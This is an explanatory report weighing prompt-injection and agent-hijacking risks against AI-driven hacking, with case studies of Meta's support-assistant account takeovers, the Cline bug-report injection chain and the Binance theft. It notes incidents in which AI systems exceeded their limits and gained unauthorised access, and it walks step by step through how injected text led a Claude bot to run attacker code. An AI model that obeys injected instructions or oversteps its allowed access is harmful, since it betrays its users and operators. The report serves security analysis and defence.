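# Hijacked AI agents and AI-driven hacking: which security risk deserves priority

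## The two kinds of risk and the dispute over priority

Artificial intelligence creates two kinds of computer-security risk. Attackers can trick or take over AI tools that companies and individuals already use, such as an assistant that sorts email or a bot that answers customers. They can also use a capable AI model to find weaknesses in other people's software and break in. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic limited access to a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its hacking ability. Security specialists have since disagreed about which risk deserves more money, staff and official attention.

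The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, draws this line in its 2026 brief *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, which covers systems deployed for innocent purposes and leaves out attackers who use AI to carry out intrusions. Some events fit neither description well. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) point to recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which AI systems exceeded their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. They distinguish these from security incidents because they use "security" to mean protecting an AI system from malicious outsiders, and in these cases the AI was the threat to outsiders.

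### AI as the target

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as email, a browser or a command line, so it can act as well as write. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a plan.

*Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an explainer for software engineers, describes the model as working on one long document that starts with the user's request. At each step, the model produces the text that best continues the document. If that text calls for a tool, the harness runs the tool and adds the result to the document, and the model continues from there. So when a programmer asks an agent for the newest problem report on a public project, a stranger's words enter the same document as the request. The harness may add a note that those words are for information only, but the note is just more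 text, and the model sometimes disregards it.

Prompt injection exploits this with text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. In direct injection, the attacker types the text into the system. In indirect injection, the attacker hides it in material the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a code file, and needs no access to the system. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it for interview.

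Jailbreaking differs from prompt injection, though people often confuse the two. A jailbreaker gets a model to break its safety rules, for instance to obtain a recipe for a weapon. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", complains in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that developers who confuse the two ignore prompt injection because they don't consider a model embarrassing its maker to be their problem. The two categories can overlap. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) treats jailbreaking as the broader category and counts a jailbreak as an injection when the text impersonates someone with higher authority. The important difference for the dispute over priority is who gets hurt. A jailbreaker receives something the developer meant to refuse, whereas the victim of an indirect injection is usually the agent's own user.

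Developers cannot simply teach a model which text to obey. Older technologies had the same trouble, and engineers eventually fixed it by separating commands from data. Bruce Schneier recalls in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* that in the 1960s a whistle of the right pitch could get free calls from an American pay phone, because voices and switching commands travelled on the same line. AT&T could change or hide the tones, but the general trick worked until a new signalling system moved commands to a separate channel in the 1980s. Databases, which commonly use a language called SQL, had a similar problem. In an SQL injection attack, an attacker types a command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can now send the command and the data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command.

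David C argues that this remedy has no counterpart in a language model. The model only predicts the next token (a fragment of text) from the tokens so far, and nothing in that process marks which tokens are orders and which are material to work on. Developers can train a model to favour its operator's instructions, or put labels around outside text, but the underlying technology still does not separate the two. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) presents a theorem that perfect prevention of prompt injection is impossible where a model represents instructions and data in the same mathematical space with no enforced separation between them. Developers also tag each passage with its role, such as user request or tool output, but *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* reports that three leading models complied with requests they had no good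 reason to grant when the text imitated the style of a model's own reasoning.

David C concludes that engineers should think of the model as an unusually bad confused deputy. A confused deputy is a program that can be induced to use its privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. For example, a printing service may be able to open every file on a computer. If a user who is not allowed to read the payroll asks the service to print it, it will do so. The usual fix is for the service to check the user's permissions instead of its own. A language model cannot reliably do this because it has no dependable record of whose request it is acting on, so David C calls models "inherently confusable".

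Most of the NCSC post's practical advice follows from this. Designers should assume that the model will at some point obey the wrong person, consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to its tools, and limit those tools with ordinary, non-AI controls. David C likes a rule from an online exchange between Willison and another developer that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to that party's. An agent reading a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger would be allowed to do. If the remaining risk is too high, the task may not suit a language model.

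The impossibility result applies to models that lack an enforced separation. Engineers can enforce one outside the model, so the result is less discouraging than it sounds for an operator who follows this advice. The Frontier Model Forum describes a design called CaMeL, which turns the user's request into a small program and tracks where every piece of data came from, so that untrusted text cannot become a command unnoticed. This protection usually makes the system somewhat less useful.

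Willison offers a simpler test for one common kind of harm, the theft of data. An agent is open to it when three conditions hold together:

- it has access to private data;
- it reads content that an attacker could have written;
- it has some way to send information out.

An email assistant can easily meet all three conditions. The last is the hardest to remove, because a request to load an image can carry stolen information in its web address. *Agentic AI and Security* describes a case in which customers' support tickets flowed automatically into a company's internal tracker. A planted ticket could get an employee's agent to search for login credentials and post them as a publicly readable comment. Each component worked normally, and the danger came from combining them, which is why Willison holds that vendors cannot protect users who themselves connect tools from different sources.

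Willison also scorns products that promise to catch 95% of attacks. Researchers usually report an attack success rate, which is either the share of attempts that work or the share of scenarios in which an attack works within a set number of attempts. A 5% success rate is enough for an attacker who can send a thousand emails.

The three conditions do not cover every risk, because an agent that can delete files, move money or change account settings can do damage without sending any data out. Agent hijacking means making someone else's agent act for an attacker, by prompt injection or any other method. In the Instagram takeovers of 2026, strangers asked Meta's support assistant to attach a new email address to accounts they did not own, and it did. Willison (2026) thought this hardly qualified as prompt injection. The assistant was still a confused deputy, and it should not have been allowed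 to change accounts for unverified strangers.

### AI as the attacker

Offensive capability means how well a model can find weaknesses in software, exploit them and carry out an intrusion. These are three separate abilities, and a model can be strong in one and ordinary in another, but public argument tends to treat them as one.

*Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, distinguishes finding a vulnerability from writing an exploit. Finding a vulnerability means spotting a weakness in software, such as a line of code that could let someone corrupt a computer's memory. The weakness is called a zero-day if nobody who could fix it knows about it. Writing an exploit means producing a working method of using the weakness, such as the exact input that corrupts the memory so that the program crashes or runs the attacker's code. Many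 vulnerabilities never yield a useful exploit.

*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), notes that real attacks chain dozens of steps across many machines and take human experts hours, days or weeks. Puzzle-like "capture the flag" tests measure single skills, so AISI tests the full sequence on a cyber range, a simulated computer network. One of its ranges has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the entire network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete them. The range has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success on it is stronger evidence about attacks on neglected networks than on well-guarded ones.

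Attackers can also start from a stolen password or an old flaw that the victim never repaired, so a model that is mediocre at finding zero-days may still be dangerous if it can carry out the remaining steps cheaply.

*Vulnerabilities and exploits*, by a co-author of the Epoch AI review, argues that exploiting vulnerabilities mostly favours attackers, while finding them will favour defenders in the long run, after a difficult 2026 and 2027 in which repairs reach users slowly. That long-run advantage depends on defenders being able to use what they find. In CNA's *Fears of unfettered hacking spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI model overstated*, an experienced vulnerability researcher with early access to Mythos Preview told Reuters that for months, if not years, AI had been finding more bugs than anyone could handle. The hard part, the researcher said, was checking them, ranking them and fixing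 them without breaking something else.

The danger a model poses also depends on its harness, since the same model achieves more with good tools and a sensible plan. It depends too on whether the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters and run it outside the developer's control. A company can restrict or monitor a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall an open-weight model after releasing it.

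### What the dispute is about

Grace Huckins explained the complaint to general readers in an MIT Technology Review article in June 2026, soon after the Instagram takeovers. With the help of security experts, Huckins described the worry that alarm about powerful hacking models diverts effort from fixing much simpler failures in AI tools that people already use.

Other specialists have made similar complaints, though they don't all mean the same neglected problem. Isaac Evans, who heads the software security firm Semgrep, told Reuters that Mythos Preview was a real advance but that the official response went beyond what anyone knew about its real-world effects. Schmitter (2026), in *The Conversation About Claude Mythos Misses a Bigger Risk*, fears that security teams will over-invest in defending against the model as advertised while known flaws go unpatched. Schmitter's complaint is about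 slow patching, and patching would also weaken AI-driven attacks. Huckins worries about agents that have too much power and are poor at telling whom they serve, a problem that patching mostly doesn't fix.

The complaint contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

**The attention claim** is that governments, companies and the press give hacking models too large a share of their attention. Official behaviour gives this some support. CNA describes officials in several countries meeting banks about Mythos, and the White House weighing rules on model releases. But Coker (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, reports that security practitioners put prompt injection first for the third year running in the list kept by OWASP, a non-profit for software security. "Excessive agency", roughly an AI tool with more power than it needs, rose from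 sixth place to third. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank what the field should work on, and permission frameworks for agents came third in importance. (Some of the paper's authors work for firms that sell related services, a declared conflict of interest.) So if attention is skewed, it seems to be skewed more among policymakers and the public than among specialists.

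**The displacement claim** is that this attention takes effort from agent security. Lopsided headlines cannot establish it, because budgets for both may be growing. Better evidence would be staff, money or research time moving from agent security to work on AI-driven hacking after April 2026. *Agentic AI and Security*, published in October 2025, already quotes Schneier's view that most people building these systems were pretending the problem did not exist, so the neglect at that time must have had a cause other than Mythos Preview.

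**The harm claim** is that the lost effort would have prevented more damage than the work that replaced it. This is the hardest of the three claims to test, and the incident record is ambiguous. According to Coker, prompt injection would not make OWASP's top ten by raw incident counts. OWASP attributes this to teams fighting it hard, so that few clean cases reach a public database. That may be right, but the count would also be low if attackers were not very interested. Pustozerova and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, arguing that attackers still prefer cheaper and more reliable methods such as phishing and stolen credentials. They nonetheless want early action on attacks against agents because the potential damage is high.

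Those who would put hacking models first make nearly the same argument, that one should prepare for a large loss before it happens. Anthropic justified the restricted release of Mythos Preview as a way to let defenders secure the most important systems before similar models become widely available, and it expected the transition to be "tumultuous". IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy analysis, warns that autonomous attacks could exploit years of underinvestment in security, and calls on governments to support defensive automation and incident response now. On this view, the small number of past disasters is not a reason to wait. Anyone who accepts that reasoning for agents, where documented attacks are also few, cannot reject it for hacking models merely because no catastrophe has happened yet. The disagreement is then about how likely and how large each loss is, and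 how much an extra hour of work would reduce it.

Others think it is unnecessary to choose between the two risks. AISI responded to its own Mythos Preview results by recommending security updates, strict access controls and thorough logging, which help against online threats whether or not AI assists them. Access controls and logs also limit what a hijacked agent can do. Gekker and colleagues include both the protection of AI systems and the threat from AI-enabled attackers in a single agenda. The argument is convincing for measures that address both risks, but weaker for specialised work, because an engineer who spends a week redesigning an email agent's permissions can't spend that week repairing old servers.

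The two risks could also merge. In *I'm Worried About a Prompt Injection Worm*, Daniel Miessler imagines an attacker who collects email addresses and other places where agents read text, waits until most people have AI reading their messages, and then uses a strong open-weight model to attack them all at once. His forecast, from August 2026, assumes that open-weight models will match GPT-6 or Claude Fable 5 by early 2027.

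## Instagram accounts taken over through Meta's support assistant

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, had trouble with stolen accounts before it let AI help recover them. In 2024, 41 attorneys general urged the company to take account takeovers more seriously, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *A Bipartisan Coalition of 41 Attorneys General Call on Meta*. By December 2025, new account hacks had fallen by more than 30% in a year and Meta was testing an AI support assistant on Facebook, according to the company's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025).

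Meta launched the assistant widely on 19 March (Meta, 2026). It could reset passwords, update profile and privacy settings, and report scams. Meta's product page also listed changing a user's contact information. Most of these features worked only on Facebook at first, with Instagram to follow. But Meta had also begun offering the assistant to people who could not log in to either service, starting with some cases in the US and Canada. Someone who is locked out can't prove their identity with a password, so the support system needs other proof before giving them access to an account.

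Meta already had a two-stage procedure for reset requests, which its *Designing Account Security Across Our Apps* (2022) describes. The company first checked the request, for instance by asking for a copy of an ID or for a code sent to a device that had logged in before. It then sent the reset link to an email address or phone number already listed on the account, so a stranger who passed the first check would still have needed the owner's mailbox or phone.

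### How the takeovers worked

Krebs on Security (2026), a news site about computer crime, described the method from a video that pro-Iranian hackers posted on the messaging app Telegram. The attacker used a VPN, which disguises where a connection comes from, to appear to be near the owner's home town. The attacker then requested a password reset, opened a chat with the assistant and asked it to link a new email address to the account. The assistant sent a one-time code to the new address. The code showed only that the attacker could read email sent there, but it allowed a password reset.

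404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, the first report of the takeovers, describes a video in which the request was a few polite sentences. The VPN mattered because the support system apparently treated location as a sign of ownership, according to Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026). Location is weak evidence because anyone who knows roughly where the owner lives can fake it.

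*The Meta AI exploit*, a blog post by The CyberSec Guru that many later reports drew on, adds that some attackers passed an identity check with a fake selfie video, which they made by animating the victim's public photos with AI. Meta did not mention this when it explained the breach to regulators, so the claim still rests on that one post.

Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, calls the tool High Touch Support and attributes the breach to one failed check. The system should have rejected the request if the email address supplied did not match the one on the account. Instead, it sent a reset link to the person who made the request.

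The abuse probably lasted at least six weeks. Meta dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May in the Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026). Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March, according to 404 Media, and The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* puts the first mention late in that month. Both dates can be right, because people can discuss a flaw before anyone exploits it, and Meta may have counted only from the first suspicious reset it could identify. If the March date is right, outsiders spotted the flaw within about two weeks of the launch.

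Sources also disagree about when Meta fixed the problem. The CyberSec Guru dates an emergency fix to Friday 29 May, but Meta told Nebraska that it discovered the problem on Sunday 31 May and switched off the tool that day. Meta's date is more credible because the company has the logs and was writing to a regulator, and because Krebs on Security describes the instructions spreading across several Telegram channels on the 31st.

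Besides switching off the tool, Meta cancelled every outstanding link the faulty path had produced, required a security check on the affected accounts and told their users to reset their passwords. It promised to repair the email check before relaunching the tool and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* mentions reports of attacks after Meta announced the fix. Attackers may still have been using accounts they had already taken, or may have found another weakness.

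### How many accounts, and what they were worth

Meta told Maine that the breach affected 20,225 people, 30 of them in the state. In its letter to Nebraska, which covers 37 users there, Meta describes its count as an upper bound. It counted people whose passwords someone had reset through the tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an outsider had probably entered. Some of those logins may have come from the real owners. The Maine filing gives 19 June as the date of notice to users, two weeks after the letters to the states. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026), the first report of the filing, therefore needs correcting both where it says that Meta had notified users and where it gives the number as "at least" 20,225.

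Even so, the total fits poorly with The CyberSec Guru's statement that this was not a mass attack and that the hackers had a specific list of targets. That may be true of the thieves who went after valuable names. But unless honest owners make up nearly all of Meta's count, many of the victims were ordinary users.

An intruder could have seen the owner's private messages, contact details, date of birth, posts and activity history, and which other accounts the owner had connected. Meta did not know what, if anything, the intruders had looked at.

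The best-known accounts hijacked around that time belonged to the Obama White House, the beauty retailer Sephora and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. 404 Media reported only that the hackers' claims coincided with these takeovers. Meta confirmed the Obama White House hack to the celebrity news site TMZ but, Engadget noted, did not explain how it happened.

Short usernames were the main target for resale. Collectors pay for names of a few letters or a common word, and thieves advertised stolen ones on Telegram within minutes. The names' value is much less certain than headlines imply, because the reported figures are asking prices or guesses and none of the reports documents a completed sale at such a price. The hackers claimed on Telegram that what they had stolen could be resold for more than half a million dollars. The CyberSec Guru reports an estimate above $1 million for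 two names, @hey and @jowo, but elsewhere in the same post values @hey at five to six figures. *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access* (Tangermann, 2026) reports, citing 404 Media, that hackers were offering access to high-profile accounts for small amounts of money. Buyers also risked losing a name once Meta returned it to its owner, which would have pushed prices down.

### Whether two-factor authentication stopped the attack

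Two-factor authentication requires both a password and a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from the owner's phone. The Decoder reported that the attackers bypassed it entirely, while Tangermann wrote that the new email address let them complete it. IBTimes UK's *Instagram Hackers Bypass Two-Factor Authentication Using AI Video Generators* (2026) contradicts its headline by stating that accounts with this protection were not compromised.

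The evidence strongly suggests that two-factor authentication prevented takeovers of accounts that had it turned on. Meta told Nebraska that an attacker who had reset a password could log in only if the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication. Meta had an interest in saying so, but the hackers, who had reason to exaggerate their method, also said that it failed against protected accounts. Engadget corrected its article on 10 June to say that attackers had triggered password resets on protected accounts without getting into them.

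That correction probably explains the confusion, because a password reset on a protected account looks like a bypass, especially to an owner whose old password has stopped working. The one-time code that the assistant emailed to the attacker also resembles a second factor, but it was part of the password reset and had nothing to do with the owner's phone. Meta's total of 20,225 doesn't show whether any protected accounts were taken over, because Meta's definition excluded them from the count.

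### Prompt injection or a missing check

The CyberSec Guru and The Decoder called the attack prompt injection. Inside Retail's *How the Sephora Instagram hack exposed Meta's AI weakness* says experts quoted by Reuters also connected it to prompt injection. Willison thought the term barely fit. Meta wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in "a separate code path".

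The published request made a false claim of ownership in words that an honest customer might use. It had no hidden text and did not tell the assistant to ignore earlier instructions. Meta's letter did not disclose the assistant's instructions, so it is unclear whether the request overrode them. If they told the assistant to use only registered addresses, the attackers got it to break them, and the attack counts as a hijacking. If Meta had left that check to other software, as its explanation suggests, the assistant followed Meta's instructions throughout and the attackers only lied to it.

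It is also unclear what the assistant did. In the hackers' video, it appears to attach a new email address to the account. Meta describes a narrower failure, in which the system sent a reset link to an address that did not belong to the account. The hackers may have used "link my email" loosely to mean this. The difference matters because an assistant that can change an account's contact details would need more checks than one that can only request a reset link.

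A better model might have caught some of the takeovers. A request to recover a government account that had posted nothing since January 2017 should make any support worker suspicious, and a more careful model could have asked for further proof. Most requests gave much less reason for suspicion. A locked-out owner and a thief can type the same sentence from the same town, and even a very intelligent model can't tell them apart without some further fact about the account. A new email address that differs from the old one isn't enough to identify a thief, because people who have lost their old mailbox are among those who most need help. Refusing every request with a new address would be safe, but it would make the model nearly useless for recovery.

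In comments to Krebs on Security, Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, compared the chatbot to human support staff, whom criminals have long talked into giving them access to other people's accounts. Training staff to be warier helps a little, but it doesn't give them a way to verify the caller.

An ordinary rule outside the model would have protected accounts much better. Even if an attacker fully persuades the assistant to request a reset link to the attacker's address, the software that sends links can compare that address with the one on the account and reject the request, whatever the attacker types into the chat. The case is a rough natural experiment, since all accounts were exposed to the same assistant and the same broken check. Accounts with two-factor authentication were not taken over because that second control depended on neither.

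Requiring the addresses to match protects owners who still have their old mailbox, but those who don't need another form of proof, such as a code sent to a device they have used before. Each alternative can also fail. If The CyberSec Guru is right about the faked selfie videos, a face check is no longer strong proof. Meta's planned repair would fix the flaw the company described, but it would not settle how an automated system should deal with people who have lost access to everything on file.

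Meta and its critics disagree less than their wording suggests. The CyberSec Guru uses "prompt injection" in its headline but blames the missing authentication step rather than the language model. It recommends confirmation through an already registered contact, limits on how many resets the AI can start, and logs that flag unusual changes. The remaining disagreement is whether Meta built a check that malfunctioned or never built an adequate one. Meta's promise to "fix the authentication check" implies that one existed, but the public evidence doesn't establish more than that. Either way, "the tool worked" is a narrow defence, because the tool was part of a recovery system that Meta designed and that gave accounts to strangers.

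The case only partly supports the view that AI manipulation is the neglected threat. It shows that people with no special skill can do real damage through a deployed AI tool, without a zero-day or a powerful hacking model. But making models more resistant to injected instructions would probably have prevented little of the damage, and a conventional web form with the same bug would have sent out the same links. The neglected work here was access control, which security engineers understood long before chatbots.

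AI still made a difference because Meta used it to answer immediately, and at enormous scale, requests that might otherwise have waited for a person. It also gave attackers an interface that required no technical knowledge. Victims told 404 Media that they could not escalate their problem to a human, which made recovery harder after the automated process had gone wrong. These are reasons to test an AI tool's permissions more strictly than those of an old web form, even when the bug turns out not to be specific to AI.

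Even if alarm over Anthropic's Mythos Preview drew attention away from risks like this one, it cannot explain why Meta released the assistant with inadequate checks, because Meta launched it in March, before Anthropic restricted the model in April. The alarm could at most have delayed the discovery of the problem, and nothing in Meta's letter or the press reports suggests that it did.

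## Company AI tools hijacked in real attacks: Cline and Binance

The Instagram thieves may only have lied to an assistant that was following its instructions. A clearer case of prompt injection came in early 2026, when Cline, which makes an open-source AI coding tool, ran a bot that would carry out commands planted in a bug report. In October 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange, and used one of its internal AI tools in the theft. Binance has disclosed very little about what the tool did.

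An attack of this kind had already been shown to work on a widely used office product. In June 2025, the firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can search a company's email and documents. An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If the employee later asked about a related subject, Copilot could retrieve the email, follow the instructions and leak internal material through a web address that loaded automatically, without the employee clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no affected customers, so EchoLeak counts as a demonstration rather than a real attack.

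### How a bug report could reach Cline's users

Programmers use Cline as an extension to their code editor or as a command-line program. The project keeps its code on GitHub, a website where anyone with an account can open an "issue", a public bug report or request. On 21 December 2025 the maintainers added a bot, built on Anthropic's Claude, to read and respond to each new issue. The bot could run commands and edit files, although sorting bug reports takes little more than reading.

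The security researcher Adnan Khan noticed the danger within days. Khan, in *Clinejection*, sets out how a stranger could get from an issue to Cline's users:

1. The attacker opens an issue whose title looks like an error message and tells Claude to install a helper program. Cline's harness copied the title straight into Claude's prompt.
2. Claude installs the program, which the attacker controls. The attacker's code runs during installation, so Claude has no chance to inspect it.
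3. That code plants files in a cache, a store of reusable components. The bot shared this cache with the job that built Cline's nightly test version.
4. The nightly job loads the planted files, and the attacker's code now runs beside the credentials for publishing Cline.
5. The attacker copies those credentials and publishes a version of Cline under the company's name.

Cline had restricted the bot so that it could not change the project's source code and could directly reach only one secret, a key for Anthropic's service. The shared cache made those restrictions much less useful. Separate credentials for test versions would not have helped either, because the editor marketplaces tie a credential to a publisher rather than a single product, and Cline published the test and finished versions of its command-line program as the same package.

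Khan tried the opening steps in a copy of the project, and Claude Opus 4.5 ran the planted program in every attempt, though he does not say how many he made. He had already used the cache technique to find flaws in other projects.

He reported the problem to Cline on 1 January 2026, then followed up by email and in a message to the chief executive. Cline did not deal with the report until he published it on 9 February. According to the company's own account, *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline removed the vulnerable bots within 30 minutes of publication and began replacing its credentials. The next day an anonymous person emailed Khan, claiming to hold credentials that still worked. Khan passed this on, and Cline replied that it had replaced everything.

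Someone at Cline had deleted the wrong token (a stored credential) for npm, the service from which programmers download many software packages, so the exposed token still worked. Cline had checked its work on a management page that showed no active tokens, but the page did not list the exposed one. On 17 February an unknown person used the exposed token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program, which Cline withdrew about eight hours later.

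### Four thousand downloads, not millions of victims

The only change in the unauthorised version was an instruction to install OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source AI agent. Henrik Plate of the security firm Endor Labs rated the overall impact as low because OpenClaw is not malicious and the installation did not start its background service (The Hacker News, 2026). According to Rizwan, nobody stole user data, and the editor extensions were never affected.

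The larger numbers in circulation are for an attack that could have happened. Khan warned that an attacker could publish malware to "millions of developers", and Cline had celebrated five million installs of its tool. Such an attack would have required a malicious update to the editor extensions, many of which update automatically. Cline compared every published version of the extensions with its own records and found no unauthorised ones.

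The security firm StepSecurity put downloads of the bad command-line package at roughly 4,000, according to The Hacker News. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), which relays a blog post from grith.ai, describes those downloads as 4,000 installations and, in the headline, 4,000 machines. A download count can't establish either figure, because one person may download a package several times, and automated build systems and security scanners download packages too. Microsoft noticed only a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day. Rizwan gives no installation count, so the number of affected machines is unknown and may be well below 4,000.

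### Whether Cline's attacker needed the bot

An attacker could have used Khan's chain, but the evidence that this one did is circumstantial. Khan found odd failures in Cline's nightly builds between 31 January and 3 February. The failures matched the traces left by a tool he had released, which suggests that someone had poisoned the cache before he published his findings. He could not tell whether they had got in through the bot, though he thought it the most obvious path. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the thief got the token. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, an independent investigation, however, concludes that the attacker spotted Khan's public test, copied the idea and exploited the bot.

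That conclusion is probably right. The builds failed while the bot was open to everyone, and the route would have exposed the token that was stolen. Rizwan also attributes the incident to the bot, although the post-mortem contains no record of the malicious issue.

If the attacker did come in this way, the attack would almost certainly have failed without the AI tool. Rizwan writes that giving the bot a command line was "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access", which is the ability to run commands on the machine. Otherwise, an outsider would have had to take over a maintainer's account, slip malicious code past a reviewer or find a more conventional mistake in the build system. Programmers have made such mistakes without AI, but few would knowingly write a script that runs whatever a stranger types into a title. Cline did roughly that by connecting a helpful model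 to a command line, and the danger was easier to overlook because the bot's stated job was modest.

A more resistant model might have stopped this attack, which makes it a better example of prompt injection than the Instagram case. Removing the bot's access to the command line would have been a more reliable fix. Cline has since ruled out command-line access for any future bot, which will only be able to read. It has also stopped using shared caches in jobs that hold publishing credentials, and has replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that ties each release to a specific build.

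Human delay mattered at least as much as the bot. Cline left a detailed warning unanswered for more than five weeks, then failed to cancel the one credential that the attacker later used. Acting promptly on the warning or cancelling that credential might have prevented the release, without any advance in AI safety.

### How the thieves reached Binance's wallets

Binance published its initial findings on 3 November 2026, five days after the theft, and Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) describes them in detail. The attack began in June, when an engineer on the team that runs Binance's wallet systems searched for a popular AI coding tool and installed a tampered copy of Homebrew, a program for installing other software on Macs. The copy appeared in a search advertisement, according to an unnamed person cited in The Straits Times' *Binance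 hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack*. Binance's security team noticed, replaced the engineer's computer and changed the credentials, but by then the attackers had learned the engineer's role and who else worked on the wallets.

In September they approached a different engineer through a genuine job site. Someone posing as a project director arranged a video interview with a fake recruiter, then a second one with the chief executive of a company that did not exist. The engineer downloaded a coding test onto a work computer, and malware hidden in the test gave the attackers control of the computer.

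On 20 October the attackers used that computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take over the computers of two more engineers. One was the engineer from June, whose machine held a token for deploying containers (self-contained packages of running software). On 29 October the attackers logged in to the other engineer's computer with credentials stolen from the first, deployed a container and ran a script that started the theft. Binance's preliminary finding is that they gained access to the internal service that signs its transactions. If they could get this service to sign for them, they did not need to steal the wallets' private keys, and Binance's *Security Incident Update* of 30 October reported no evidence of a key leak.

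The attackers moved about 233 million of the cryptocurrency XRP out of five wallets in four minutes. They also gave their own program partial control of a Binance wallet, using an Ethereum feature that lets an account hand some of its powers to a program. According to Mynavi News' *Binance、約1兆円規模の暗号資産被害の手口を公表* (2026), this was slow to undo because suspending withdrawals did not cancel powers already recorded on the network, and Binance had divided control of its keys among several parties, so no single key could revoke those powers immediately. Binance removed the attackers' program about four hours after the first transfers.

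Binance and its partners froze or intercepted about $2.85 billion, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). That leaves roughly $3.5 billion outside their control, a loss Binance promised to absorb. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean state hacking group that it also blames for the 2025 theft of $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit. North Korea denies involvement.

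### What the AI tool did

Binance's report lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the attackers' techniques, and The National's *Binance says fake job interviews and internal AI tool used* (2026) quotes the report's phrase "used as a springboard". According to Mynavi News, the report does not disclose which of the tool's functions the attackers abused. HeadTopics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* adds that Binance did not say what the tool was or how it gave the attackers control of the laptops.

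Some press coverage includes guesses about the missing details. ITPro's *Fake interviews, compromised laptops, and dodgy software packages* reports that the hackers exploited a flaw in the tool, but the other accounts of Binance's report do not support this claim. In the headline of *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened*, Landymore (2026) blames "vibe coding", which means writing software by telling an AI what to build. An engineer was trying to install an AI coding tool in June, but the harm came from a fake installer for ordinary software. The tool the attackers used in October was a different one, inside Binance.

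At least three explanations fit the published facts:

- The attackers may have planted instructions in material that the tool read, and the tool then acted on the other engineers' computers. This would be prompt injection, and Binance would need to keep untrusted text away from powerful tools.
- They may have used the tool as any logged-in employee could. If it was able to run commands on colleagues' machines, they only had to ask, and the remedy would be tighter limits on what one employee can do to another's computer.
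- They may have broken into the tool through a conventional software flaw or a stolen credential, in which case its AI model might have been irrelevant.

Binance has rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which hints that permissions were part of the problem, but a company that had just lost $6 billion would probably rebuild them whatever the cause. Until Binance publishes more, nobody can fairly cite the theft as prompt injection or be sure that the tool was an agent.

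### Whether the tool was the only novelty

In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, chief executive of the security firm Cybore, said the theft was new because the attackers could use the victim's own AI. Every other step was classic, he argued, and "none of it required a model." Those steps included the poisoned installer, the fake recruiter, the reused credentials and the overly broad permission to deploy software.

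The history of such thefts mostly supports this. Help Net Security describes years of North Korean campaigns built on fake job offers, and Michael Barnhart of the security firm DTEX told The Straits Times that experts and officials had long warned about them. The malware was also less unusual than Binance suggested by calling it "zero-day malware". The vulnerability analyst Will Dormann objected that no such thing exists. "Zero-day" refers to software flaws, but here an employee ran a malicious program that Binance's protection failed to recognise.

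Segal goes too far in two respects. The abuse of Ethereum's delegation feature was hardly a standard part of a fake-recruiter scam. Binance called it "an advanced transaction-authorisation method", and it helped the theft continue after the company had begun to respond. Also, even if no step required a model, the attackers may have used one to help with the malware, the false identities or the script that moved the money. The published findings do not show whether they did. The safest claim is that the internal tool is the only part of the attack where Binance has publicly reported a role for AI.

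Segal's company sells a system that detects suspicious activity in Zoom calls, so it stands to gain from fear of fake interviews. But Segal's advice does little to promote that product. Segal thinks employees have no reliable way to recognise a fake employer, because real coding interviews also involve downloading and running unfamiliar code. The better protection is to run such code on a virtual machine, a simulated computer that the user can delete afterwards. Segal also suggests that companies promise in advance not to punish employees who report a mistake made while job hunting, since those who suspect an infection otherwise have a reason to keep quiet.

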